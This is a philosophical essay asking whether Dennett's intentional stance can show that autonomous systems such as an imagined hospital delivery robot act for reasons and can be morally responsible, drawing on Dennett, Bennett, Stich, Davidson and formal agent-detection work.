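# Can the intentional stance ground reasons and moral responsibility for autonomous systems?

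## The question and the notions it needs

The intentional stance is a way of predicting and explaining a system's behavior by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the idea from the early 1970s and applied it to people, animals and chess computers. Many people now talk about robots and chatbots in this way. Philosophers disagree about whether such talk can establish that a machine acts for reasons and, if it can't, how much of the case for holding the machine morally responsible remains.

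In an invented case, a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. Its planner is a language model, a program trained to continue text. Software turns the camera images and the delivery list into a written description, the model writes the next step, and a motor controller carries it out. While taking an urgent medicine to a woman on the fourth floor, the robot comes upon a male patient lying on the corridor floor. It stops beside him and calls staff, and nurses come to look after him. The medicine arrives late, and the woman is harmed. Visitors who saw what happened readily say that the robot stopped because it believed the man needed help.

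That explanation may be only a convenient way of talking. But if it is true, it seems to be the start of a case for praising or blaming the robot, since people ordinarily judge one another by what they did and why.

### Autonomous systems and reasons

An autonomous system is an artificial system that selects and carries out actions without a human choosing each one. The robot qualifies because a pharmacist gave it the delivery but nobody chose the stop. An autonomous system does not need a body. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), gives as examples both Sony's robot dog AIBO, which adapts its walk to its owner's house, and the software behind Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which assigns tasks to workers, checks their work and pays them.

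Autonomy also comes in degrees. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung holds that a system has minimal autonomy if it can start acting without being prompted, and high autonomy if it relies more on learning than on what its designers built in. By that measure, ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it. The hospital robot is somewhere in between, since it waits for an order and then runs without further prompting. Sven Nyholm has argued that such machines do not act on their own at all, because humans start, supervise and manage what they do. Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers that a system may be an agent during its active phases and dormant otherwise, like a hibernating animal.

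The word "reason" has several senses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. The man's being on the floor counts in favour of stopping, and the woman's need for her medicine counts in favour of going on. Both reasons are pro tanto, meaning that each gives some support to its action but can be defeated by a stronger reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason to keep quiet. Normative reasons exist even when nobody notices them, so a porter who walked past the man while looking at his phone also had a reason to stop.

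A motivating reason is the consideration an agent actually acted on, which may differ from a good reason for the same action. For example, a government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, namely that the tax will reduce child obesity, yet impose it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is not, so he has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that he believes she has been unfaithful is what explains the killing. Some facts explain behaviour without indicating any motivating reason. If the robot had halted beside the man because its battery ran flat, the battery would explain the halt, but we would not say that the robot had halted for a reason.

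So the visitors in the corridor are making a claim about a motivating reason, and it could be true even if they had misread the scene. If the man was an electrician lying down to reach a socket, nobody needed help, but the robot could still have stopped because it took him to need it. Conversely, the fact that there was good reason to stop doesn't show that the robot stopped for that reason. This is easy to miss because, when a machine does the sensible thing, people tend to assume it did so for the sensible reason.

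### Causing harm, being liable, being responsible

The robot's stop was one of the causes of the delay that harmed the woman, so the robot was causally responsible for the harm. A fallen ceiling tile could have been causally responsible in the same way. Moral responsibility, by contrast, means being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one did. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difference with a scientist carrying a glass tube of toxin. In one version, a fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. In another, she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose. She causes the deaths in both versions but is to blame only in the second. Someone can be a fitting target of blame without deserving a penalty, since the wrong may be too small.

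The chapter also identifies role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. The hospital's engineers have a duty to test the robot's behaviour around fallen patients, and they had this duty before anything went wrong.

Legal liability concerns whom the law requires to pay or answer for a harm. Legislators can settle it on practical grounds, so a finding of liability leaves open whether the liable party is morally responsible. In many countries, the maker of a defective product must compensate people whom the product injures even if the maker took reasonable care. A parliament could go further and make the robot itself liable, with an insurance fund to cover claims, without anyone thinking that the robot deserved blame.

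The moral question has some urgency because of what philosophers call the responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow have argued that when a learning machine makes a mistake, there may be no human whom it would be fair to blame. This differs from the ordinary difficulty of dividing blame among many contributors. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, for example, crew and designers had all made errors, and the difficulty was working out how much each was to blame. The handbook chapter rejects Matthias and Sparrow's claim, but if they were right, a robot that could itself be responsible would be one way to fill the gap.

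Most theorists accept at least two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. The agent must have the right sort of control over what it does, and it must know such things as what it is doing and which moral considerations apply. Acting for reasons seems to involve both control and knowledge, which is why it is central to this report.

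### Compatibilism

Determinism is the thesis that the distant past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilism is the view that an agent can be free or morally responsible even if determinism is true of its actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) divides the worry that compatibilists try to answer into two parts. If only one future is possible, it seems that nobody can do anything other than what they do. And if causes from before a person's birth guarantee her actions, it seems that she is not their ultimate source. Some compatibilists reply that people can do otherwise, in the sense that matters, even in a deterministic world. Others deny that responsibility requires this ability. List cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% of respondents described themselves as compatibilists.

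The worry is especially clear for a robot, because its engineers could in principle write down every arithmetical step between the camera image and the stop. Randomness, which some language models partly rely on to select words, does little to remove the worry. A robot that stopped because of a random number would have no more control over stopping than one whose program made the stop inevitable.

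### The argument

With these notions in hand, one can expand the visitors' remark into an argument that starts from prediction and ends at responsibility:

1. An agent is morally responsible for what it does only if it acts for reasons.
2. A system acts for reasons if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour.
3. The intentional stance reliably predicts the behaviour of some autonomous systems.
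4. Being a determined mechanism does not exclude moral responsibility.
5. So some autonomous systems meet a central condition of moral responsibility.

Premises 2 and 3 together entail that some autonomous systems act for reasons. Premise 1 makes that result relevant to responsibility. Someone who grants these three premises might still object that no determined mechanism could be responsible, whatever conditions it met, and premise 4 blocks this objection.

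The conclusion is deliberately modest, since a robot might act for reasons without meeting any of the further conditions for moral responsibility. List makes a closely related argument about free will. He says that an entity has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and controls its actions through its own intentional states. He thinks some AI systems may qualify, but that moral responsibility requires more than free will, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral cognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with a program that plays Space Invaders. The program adjusts its moves flexibly to reach its goal and has some grasp of which moves work, but it would be odd to praise it for saving the Earth's cities, because it has no sense of right and wrong and no projects beyond the game. *Moral Responsibility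 and Autonomous Technologies* adds a different kind of condition, that praise and blame must be able to affect their target, and holds that no present machine meets it.

Cases of forgetting cast doubt on premise 1. Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas describe Randy, who promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and passes the shop without remembering. He seems to owe an apology, even though his forgetting didn't come from any decision, intention or judgement. One reply is that the processes that steer attention are responsive to reasons, so Randy did have the relevant sort of control. Another is to restrict premise 1 to actions and treat lapses and omissions separately. This restriction barely weakens the argument here, because the robot acted when it stopped and called for help.

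Whether premise 3 holds depends largely on how demanding the test is. Dung accepts that attributing goals to a chess program, such as capturing the opponent's queen, can help people understand its play, but denies that it helps to attribute the goal of correct sums to a pocket calculator. List's test is stricter. He would attribute free will only to systems that are better explained as agents, and he would deny it even to the chess computer because we can explain its moves perfectly well without mentioning choice. The hospital robot is a stronger candidate than the chess computer, because nobody on the ward could predict what it will do from the numbers inside its planner, whereas a nurse can use the prediction that "it will stop if it thinks someone is hurt".

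### Two questions inside premise 2

Premise 2 is the step from successful prediction to acting for reasons. It conflates two separate questions: whether the system has reasons for what it does, and how its inner processes produce those reasons and turn them into behaviour.

Two robots could behave identically on the evening in question through different inner processes. One has a planner state that registers that a person is in distress, and it would have driven on without that state. The other stops for any large object at floor level and calls staff whenever something blocks its way. "It believed he needed help" predicts both equally well as long as the only large objects they meet on the floor are fallen patients. A follower of Dennett can fairly reply that "reliably" in premise 2 has to mean across a wide range of situations, and that a sack of laundry would soon expose the second robot,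 which would call nurses to it. This still leaves the question about inner processes open, because more successful predictions only add to the record of behaviour, and that question concerns what causes the behaviour.

People routinely answer the question about having reasons without answering the question about inner processes. Everyone in the corridor knows that the nurse ran because she heard the call, even though they don't know what her neurons were doing. A defender of premise 2 can say that machines should be treated the same way. But we already assume that something inside other people corresponds to the word "belief", and whether anything inside the robot does is part of the dispute.

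Philosophers friendly to Dennett have themselves distinguished having goals that are useful for prediction from acting for reasons. Dung holds that a system has goals, in a minimal sense, whenever attributing them is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling it, and that no deeper cognitive state is necessary. He thinks acting for reasons is more demanding because it requires beliefs that cause the behaviour and are the system's own. He suggests that it may also require an ability to reflect on one's reasons and to endorse or reject them. Patrick Butlin requires less, arguing that certain learning systems act for reasons because they represent what their actions will lead to and how valuable each outcome is, and choose accordingly. But even his account depends on what the system represents and how it uses those representations, which we may not learn by predicting its behaviour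 successfully. List also treats control as a separate condition, which requires that the agent's intentional states make the difference to what it does.

If premise 2 is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion about robots, but premise 4 may well survive, because most compatibilists never relied on premise 2. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. P. F. Strawson had earlier defended compatibilism by appealing to the reactive attitudes, meaning resentment, gratitude and similar responses to other people's good or ill will. Both were writing about people and could take for granted that people act for reasons, so neither needed a theory of how an observer's predictions could establish this. A doctoral thesis, *Reasons-Responsive Machine Compatibilism* (2022), uses another approach, based on reasons-responsiveness,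 the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. It classes present and near-future autonomous systems as reasons-responsive entities that someone has manipulated.

List's own defence is more vulnerable. He grants that a computer's circuits may allow only one next state, but maintains that several actions can still be open to the system when it is described as an agent. He thinks this description is justified because it explains the system best. A critic who refuses to infer agency from good explanation will reject this defence, at least for machines, and will have to defend premise 4 in some other way.

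Premise 4 cannot make up for the loss of premise 2 either, because it only removes an obstacle to responsibility and gives no positive grounds for it. A thermostat is a determined mechanism too, and compatibilism doesn't justify blaming one. Anyone who gives up premise 2 and still wants to hold the robot responsible needs another way to show that it stopped for a reason.

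## Dennett's intentional stance and what makes an attribution true

According to premise 2, a system acts for reasons if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. To judge that premise, we need to know what would make "it believed the man needed help" true of the robot. Dennett changed his answer over the years, and his readers still disagree about it, but he hardly changed his account of how the predictions work.

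### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. One way, which he calls the physical stance, is to start from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, and follow the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. In practice, people take the physical stance towards a computer mainly when something has gone wrong, for instance when they predict that it will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

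A player who knows the program can work through its instructions instead and ignore what the circuits are made of. This is the design stance, which predicts a system's behavior from what it is built to do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from its setting when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock breaks or is filled with liquid helium, the prediction fails and only the physical stance helps.

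By 1971, Dennett thought, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. A player's best hope was to take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move, given the rules, the goal of winning and the computer's information about the game, and expecting the computer to make it. This stance assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a fault or a weakness in the program can make the prediction wrong. The same person can, without contradiction, use the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

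People in the hospital do much the same with the robot. A technician who sees a worn wheel predicts that the robot will drift to the left. An engineer who knows that the motor controller cuts out at low charge predicts that it will halt before it reaches the lift. The nurse, who knows neither fact, predicts that it will stop if it thinks someone is hurt.

### How an intentional prediction works

*True Believers* contains Dennett's clearest statement of the procedure. The predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. She predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

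The "ought" here reflects a familiar rule. We assume that people believe the truths that their experience has made available to them and that matter to them. If a man watched someone load a gun, we are slow to accept that he didn't know it was loaded. We don't assume that he knows how many people in the room wear glasses, although he could have counted. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually includes several true beliefs, for example that a clever friend with no wish to deceive him told him so. We attribute desires by starting with things like food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adding whatever the person believes is a means to them.

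The nurse can apply these rules to the robot. Its camera was pointing at the man, so it ought to believe that he is on the floor. It has an order for the fourth floor, so it ought to believe that a medicine is due there. Suppose she also credits it with wanting to deliver medicines and wanting patients to come to no harm. She still can't predict whether it will stop until she knows which desire is stronger. Dennett acknowledged in 1971 that the method yields no good prediction when the goals and information do not favour any single move.

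He also acknowledged that attributions of belief and desire depend on each other. We expect a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another to go for the cheese. If it runs to the cat, we can still assume it is rational if we suppose that it didn't see the cat. To keep such adjustments from being arbitrary, Dennett relied on regularities in behaviour, the animal's evident needs, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. The robot has no comparable evolutionary history, so the nurse must rely on its past behaviour and on what she thinks its engineers wanted.

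### What would make the attribution true

In the 1971 article, Dennett seems to avoid claiming that the chess computer has any beliefs. He writes that in defining intentional systems he is not saying that they really have beliefs and desires, only that we can explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing them. Someone who preferred to speak of "belief-analogues" would make the same predictions. These passages support the instrumental reading, on which attributions of belief to a system are useful for prediction but not true.

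Dennett's later work also gives the instrumental reading some support. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of a consensus he saw emerging among philosophers of mind that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although in practice we can't do without talking about them.

If the instrumental reading is right, premise 2 is false, because a useful fiction about the robot can't show that it had a reason to stop. The same would hold of the nurses. Nobody would really act on beliefs and desires, and given premise 1, it is hard to see how anyone could be morally responsible. Dennett did not want this result. In a passage Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett writes that if people can never truly be said to want or believe anything, they can never truly be said to act responsibly either.

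In *True Believers*, Dennett makes the much bolder claim that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This is the constitutive reading, on which having beliefs consists in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Dennett contrasts two pictures of belief. In one, having a belief is like having a virus, a matter of what is going on inside the person, while in the other it is like having style or talent, which depends partly on the interests of whoever is asking. He thinks each picture is partly right, because belief is perfectly objective but we can discern it only by adopting the predictive strategy.

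The constitutive reading makes premise 2 close to true by definition, at least if acting on beliefs and desires is enough for acting for reasons. It also places very few requirements on the system's inner workings. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, built to match a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same behaviour by a different method. Since the same attributions predict the actions of all three, they all count as having the same beliefs. Dennett had a moral motive for wanting this result. If beliefs do not depend on any particular inner organisation, discoveries about the brain are very unlikely to show that people have no beliefs and so are not moral agents.

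"Real Patterns" (1991) is Dennett's fullest answer to the objection that beliefs of this kind exist only in the observer's mind. He argues that a pattern is present in some data if the data can be described in a way that is shorter than listing every element. For example, if a printer prints a row of black squares but gets some of the dots wrong at random, "black squares, except for these dots" is shorter than a complete list of dots, so the pattern is real even if nobody has noticed it. As the errors increase, the description gets longer, until it is no shorter than the list. Dennett accepts that two observers might find different patterns in the same noisy data, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which of them is right.

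He held that beliefs and desires are real in this sense. A passage from *True Believers*, reprinted on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, compares a Martian who predicts human affairs by physics alone with an Earthling who uses the intentional stance. The Martian charts countless possible physical paths, so the success of the Earthling's simple prediction would look like a miracle to anyone without the intentional strategy. Similarly, the robot may approach a fallen patient from the left or the right, in daylight or under lamps, with a different camera image each time. "It stops for people who need help" covers all these cases in a few words. If the robot keeps stopping for such people with few exceptions, its behaviour has a real pattern, and on the constitutive reading belief requires nothing more.

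List defends a third position, the indicator reading, on which the success of the intentional stance is evidence of real inner states but is not what makes them real. He compares this to physics. We can explain a great deal by assuming that gravity exists, and this is evidence that it does, but gravity does not consist in the success of our explanations.

On the indicator reading, premise 2 is too strong as stated. Successful prediction would be evidence that the robot acts for reasons, but other evidence could outweigh it. For example, engineers might discover that the robot's stops all come from a circuit that detects large objects near the floor. List's comparison also suggests a limit to what the evidence can establish. Newton treated gravity as a force acting at a distance, and Einstein replaced this with the curvature of spacetime. Newton's successful predictions were good evidence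 that there was something to explain, but much weaker evidence for his account of what it was. Similarly, the nurse's successful predictions might be good evidence that something in the robot functions as a belief, but give her little information about what it is or how it works.

### Thermostats and Bennett's unity condition

The constitutive reading seems to count far too many things as believers. In *True Believers*, Dennett applies the strategy to clams, which will not relax their grip on their shells until they are convinced that the danger has passed, and to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He also mentions an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second best.

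Dennett was willing to grant the thermostat something like a few beliefs, and held that it differs from us in degree. Nothing in a simple thermostat ties its inner state to the temperature of a room, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank. As engineers add more sensors and responses, the device's behavior fits fewer and fewer surroundings, and it makes more sense to say that its states are about one particular thing. On his view, there is no moment in this process when a mere device becomes a real believer.

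Jonathan Bennett, who considered himself an ally of Dennett, thought that this conceded too much. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) points out that chemistry could in principle explain each thing an animal does, and that chemical explanations are more general and more precise than explanations in terms of thoughts and wants. We therefore need a justification for explaining behavior by thoughts and wants. Bennett justifies it with what he calls the unity condition, under which we may attribute thoughts and wants only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common.

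Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and adding that the creature wants food explains nothing further. Another animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The common feature of these cases is that the animal could do something to get food, and did. Only someone who considers what the animal wants can predict that it will go after a rabbit *somehow*. Bennett also allows for mistakes. An animal that snaps at a piece of bark may still be seeking food, so long as the situation sufficiently resembles ones in which food is available.

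The thermostat fails this test, because "when the temperature falls below the setting, close the switch" covers everything it does. The test also helps to decide *what* a system believes or wants. When a monkey gives an alarm call, it may want the others to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. Bennett says that to support the first interpretation, we would need cases in which the call is likely to make the others respond to the leopard in some way other than climbing a tree.

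It therefore matters what else the hospital robot does. If it calls nurses to a man on the floor, fetches a technician for someone trapped in a lift and lets a lost visitor follow it to the exit, these episodes may have nothing in common except that somebody needed help. But if it stops only for large objects at floor level, a description of the stimulus is enough, and attributing to it a belief about the man's needs adds nothing.

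Dennett came close to accepting the unity condition. Bennett quotes him as saying that confirming a much simpler mechanical explanation counts against the more elaborate intentional one. But Dennett never officially adopted the condition, and he kept the word "stance", which Bennett thought made him sound less of a realist than he was. List draws a similar line when he denies free will to the thermostat and the chess computer. Adopting the unity condition would improve premise 2 by excluding thermostats and tentacles. But the condition is still a test of behaviour, so it leaves the question about inner processes open.

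### Stich's objection to ideal rationality

The procedure in *True Believers* begins by assuming perfect rationality, but people are not perfectly rational. In 1971, Dennett claimed that when a prediction about someone fails, we first suppose that the person lacked some information or had different goals, and only later question their rationality. Stich replies that we don't do this. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, he concludes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Similarly, an astronaut may steer badly because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. If a person's beliefs are those an ideally rational system would have, we can't describe either mistake.

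This matters for responsibility because our judgements of blame often depend on what we can expect from imperfect people. In one of Stich's examples, a safety engineer called Oscar fails to prevent an explosion. His data logically implied the danger, but only through a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. We excuse Oscar, even though an ideal reasoner would have seen the danger. We don't excuse his colleague Otto, who says that he saw the red light and remembered the evacuation plan, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation.

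Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. The "hard line" keeps the ideal and leaves lapses to be explained from the design stance or the physical stance. Dennett sometimes supports it by suggesting that natural selection favours true beliefs and rational ways of forming them. Stich answers that selection may well favour false beliefs, for example in an animal that falls ill once and then treats every similar food as poisonous. The "soft line" starts from the ideal and subtracts the particular system's weaknesses. Dennett hesitated over this, at one point comparing it to a chess rule that permits a certain number of illegal moves. He later agreed that people learn a great deal about one another's typical failings and use that knowledge in their predictions, but he insisted that it rests on an underlying framework of rationality.

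The soft line seems good enough for premise 2, which requires only that the predictions be reliable. Stich himself prefers it to the hard line but thinks the ideal is unnecessary. He thinks we describe other people's beliefs by comparing them with ourselves, so we can easily describe what someone believes when their mistakes are familiar, but are unsure what to say when their mistakes are bizarre. The disagreement could matter more for machines than for people. Suppose the robot reliably stops for fallen patients unless they are wearing striped pyjamas, a mistake no porter would make. On Stich's view, we would begin to doubt that the robot had ever had a belief about people needing help. A follower of Dennett could treat the mistake as an odd defect in an otherwise rational agent, as long as it didn't make too many predictions fail.

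Stich also doubts that beliefs understood as aids to prediction can support moral responsibility. Dennett had conceded that discovering that certain people were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians would upset our view of them as believers and moral agents. Yet the puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as before. Stich concludes that the concept of belief that matters to morality is not an instrumental one, though he admits that he can offer little more than a hunch. One could reply that the puppets have beliefs but are not responsible for their actions because someone else controls them. In that case, the example does not count against premise 2 but shows that responsibility requires more than having beliefs.

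### The regress objection

In 1971, Dennett held that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how somebody tries to predict and explain what it does. But trying to predict something is itself an intentional act that requires beliefs and aims. If the robot has beliefs only because a nurse takes a stance towards it, it seems that the nurse has beliefs only because someone takes a stance towards her, and so on without end. The regress would stop if some people had beliefs that did not depend on anyone's stance, but then Dennett's account would not be true of those people.

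His later writings contain a reply. On the constitutive reading, a system has beliefs if it is *predictable* from the intentional stance, whether or not anyone ever predicts it, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water. A pattern in the sense of "Real Patterns" exists whenever a shorter description of the data exists, so the robot's behaviour would show the same pattern in a corridor with nobody watching. This reply stops the regress, but it isn't available on the instrumental reading, which denies that there are any facts about belief.

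A critic may still object that this account is circular, since it seems to explain belief by what a predictor could do, and a predictor itself has beliefs. This would be a serious problem if Dennett were trying to define belief in purely physical terms, but the 1987 sketch that Fodor and Lepore discuss starts from the assumption that no such reduction is possible. The objection would also be weaker if a mechanical calculation could make the predictions.

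### Comparing the descriptions by probability

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose such a calculation. They describe a system both as a device, which is a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and as an agent, which has a goal and tends to choose whatever best serves it. Each description gives some probability to the observed behaviour, and they use Bayes' rule to turn these probabilities into a probability that the system is an agent.

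A simplified example, not from the paper, shows how this works. The robot passes ten junctions, and at each it can turn towards the ward or away from it. Under the goal hypothesis, it is trying to reach the ward and turns towards it with probability 0.9. Under the no-goal hypothesis, that probability is 0.5. Suppose the robot turns towards the ward nine times and away once.

- The goal hypothesis gives this sequence a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.0387.
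- The no-goal hypothesis gives it a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098.

The first number is about 40 times the second. If the observer thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, she should now be about 97.5% confident that the robot has the goal. With only eight correct turns, the odds would fall to about 4 to 1, and with seven they would favour the no-goal hypothesis by about 2 to 1. The odds also depend on how much she knew in advance. If the robot might have been heading for any of four wards, she has to divide the initial probability of the goal hypothesis among them, and the odds could fall to about 10 to 1.

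Suppose instead that the robot is following a stored list of ten turns, all of which lead towards the ward, and that it obeys each entry with a probability of 0.9. This hypothesis gives the observed turns the same probability as the goal hypothesis, so we can't use the record to choose between them. Their predictions differ only in a new situation, such as when builders close a corridor. A robot with the goal should then find another way to the ward, but the list contains no detours.

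The tie is slightly misleading, because the observer picked that list after seeing the turns. There are 1,024 possible lists of ten two-way turns. If she had given them all equal probability beforehand, together they would have predicted each turn with probability 0.5, no better than the no-goal hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior with a similar effect, which halves the weight of a description for every extra bit of length. A list gets longer with each junction, while "reach the ward" stays the same length. But a device's program might also include a general procedure for planning routes. It could then describe any agent with a fixed amount of extra length, so even a very long record would favour the agent description only by a limited amount.

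Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions used only the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it. The agent descriptions gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the calculation favoured the agent description by about 900 to 1. It still strongly favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation strongly favoured the device description. When the triangle moved at random, the device description had a probability of 0.92.

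In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The agent description beat the device description only when it allowed for changes of goal. The result therefore depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. The wall-following run has a related weakness, since the goals compared did not include staying close to the walls. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative. They also leave out the design stance, although an engineer would most naturally take it towards a robot.

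On their account, the thermostat is a difficult case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so neither description has a clear advantage. A mechanical description of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, however, would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

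It is uncertain how far the method extends beyond toy cases. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the method's inventors tried it only in small grid worlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments with a related method that also examines a system's internals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more basic doubt. We can generally interpret a given system as an agent in many ways, and the paper questions whether we can in principle separate agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is the best possible for some task. If that is right, a high score for the goal hypothesis means that it did better than the particular hypotheses it was compared with. On the indicator reading this is useful evidence, but it is weak support for the claim that the robot is a believer in the fullest sense.

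### A separate stance for AI

In *The AI-Stance* (2023), Anna Strasser and Michael Wilby argue that none of Dennett's stances suits the machines that people now work alongside. They think the design stance credits these machines with too little, because they act in rational patterns within the tasks they were built for, and the intentional stance credits them with too much, because it encourages people to see them as full agents and even as morally responsible. Dennett himself did not draw this moral conclusion, and reserved a further "personal stance" for treating something as an ethical being.

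Strasser and Wilby's proposed "AI-stance" treats a machine as fully rational in choosing means but as having no rational capacity regarding ends. The machine can find the best way to reach a goal, perhaps better than any human, but it can't evaluate or reconsider the goal itself, which comes from its designers or users. The stance applies only when the machine is working with someone on a shared task, within the domain it was built for.

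This departs less from Dennett than it may appear to. His chess computer also had fixed goals, and he called its rationality "pinched and artificial". Still, the proposal usefully separates two things that premise 2 does not distinguish. Someone who takes the AI-stance can say that the robot had a reason to turn left, namely that the ward was that way, while denying that it had any reason of its own to go to the ward.

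The stop beside the fallen man is harder to describe in these terms. If the engineers had written a rule that helping patients comes before punctual delivery, the robot would only have been choosing means to ends that they had already ranked. But nobody chose the stop, and the engineers may never have considered such a conflict. Strasser and Wilby cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that, in the standard approaches to AI, a machine's objective comes from outside it. But the robot's planner was trained to continue text, and that objective includes nothing about patients or medicines. From that objective alone, we can't tell how the planner came to put the man before the delivery, or whether doing so was already a simple case of weighing one end against another.

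## Whether a reason that fits the behaviour is the reason that produced it

When the hospital robot stops beside the man on the floor, as the nurse predicted, the reason she attributed to it fits what it did. But that reason may not be its motivating reason, because a reason can fit an action perfectly and play no part in producing it.

### Davidson's challenge

Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that a reason can fit an action without being the reason the person acted. He held that we explain an action by giving a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, illustrates this with Smith, who embraces Jones because he wants to appear warm and believes that an embrace will make him appear so. If Smith had the same desire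 and belief but embraced Jones only to steal his wallet, the desire to appear warm would make the embrace just as reasonable, but it wouldn't be why he did it.

Davidson thought that the wish and the belief caused the embrace in the first story and not in the second. His main argument, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, was that there is no real alternative. If we say only that Smith had attitudes that made the embrace reasonable, we leave out what connects those attitudes to the embrace, and Davidson could see no connection other than causation. The dominant position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that explanations by reasons are somehow causal.

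Some philosophers deny that reasons are causes. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts that Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have each met Davidson's challenge without treating reasons as causes. For example, one could say that Smith was after the wallet because he would have let go as soon as he had it. This answer would suit a follower of Dennett, since it appeals to what Smith would do and not to anything inside him. Capraru still defends the causal view, but on different grounds. He argues that people often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if their reasons cause their actions and otherwise looks like a staggering coincidence.

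That argument is weaker for machines, because there is another explanation of the match. An alarm clock has no reasons, yet it is no coincidence that it rings when its owner has reason to get up. Similarly, if the robot usually stops where there is good reason to stop, its engineers or its training may have fitted crude rules to people's reasons.

### Two ways the robot could have stopped

Suppose the robot's motor controller has an obstacle rule. It cuts power to the wheels whenever a large object is less than a metre ahead, and signals to staff if the object doesn't move. A robot with only this rule would also call nurses to a sack of laundry, which would soon show that it wasn't responding to a person's need for help. The harder case is a robot that has both the rule and a planner that registers when people need help. On the evening in question, the planner registered that the man needed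 help and began to write an instruction to stop, but the controller had already cut the power.

Here the visitors may be right that the robot believed the man needed help and that this was a good reason to stop, but they are wrong that it stopped for that reason. Further tests of its behaviour won't correct them. With the obstacle rule switched off, the robot would stop for people and steer around laundry, which supports attributing the belief to it but doesn't settle what stopped the wheels on this occasion. The controller's log would settle that, because it records when the power went off. However, consulting the log means leaving the intentional stance for the design stance.

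We can set out the objection to premise 2 as follows:

- A system acts for a reason only if its taking that reason into account produces the action.
- The same beliefs and desires can fit a system's behaviour equally well whether or not they produce it.
- Someone who takes the intentional stance attributes whichever beliefs and desires best fit the behaviour.
- So successful prediction from the intentional stance doesn't show that a system acted for the reasons attributed to it.

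The opening claim is Davidson's, and opponents of the causal view will reject the word "produces". Dennett himself accepts the claim about how the stance works. As Stich explains, Dennett holds that describing something as an intentional system commits us to nothing about its workings, except that they somehow result in behaviour we can predict in this way.

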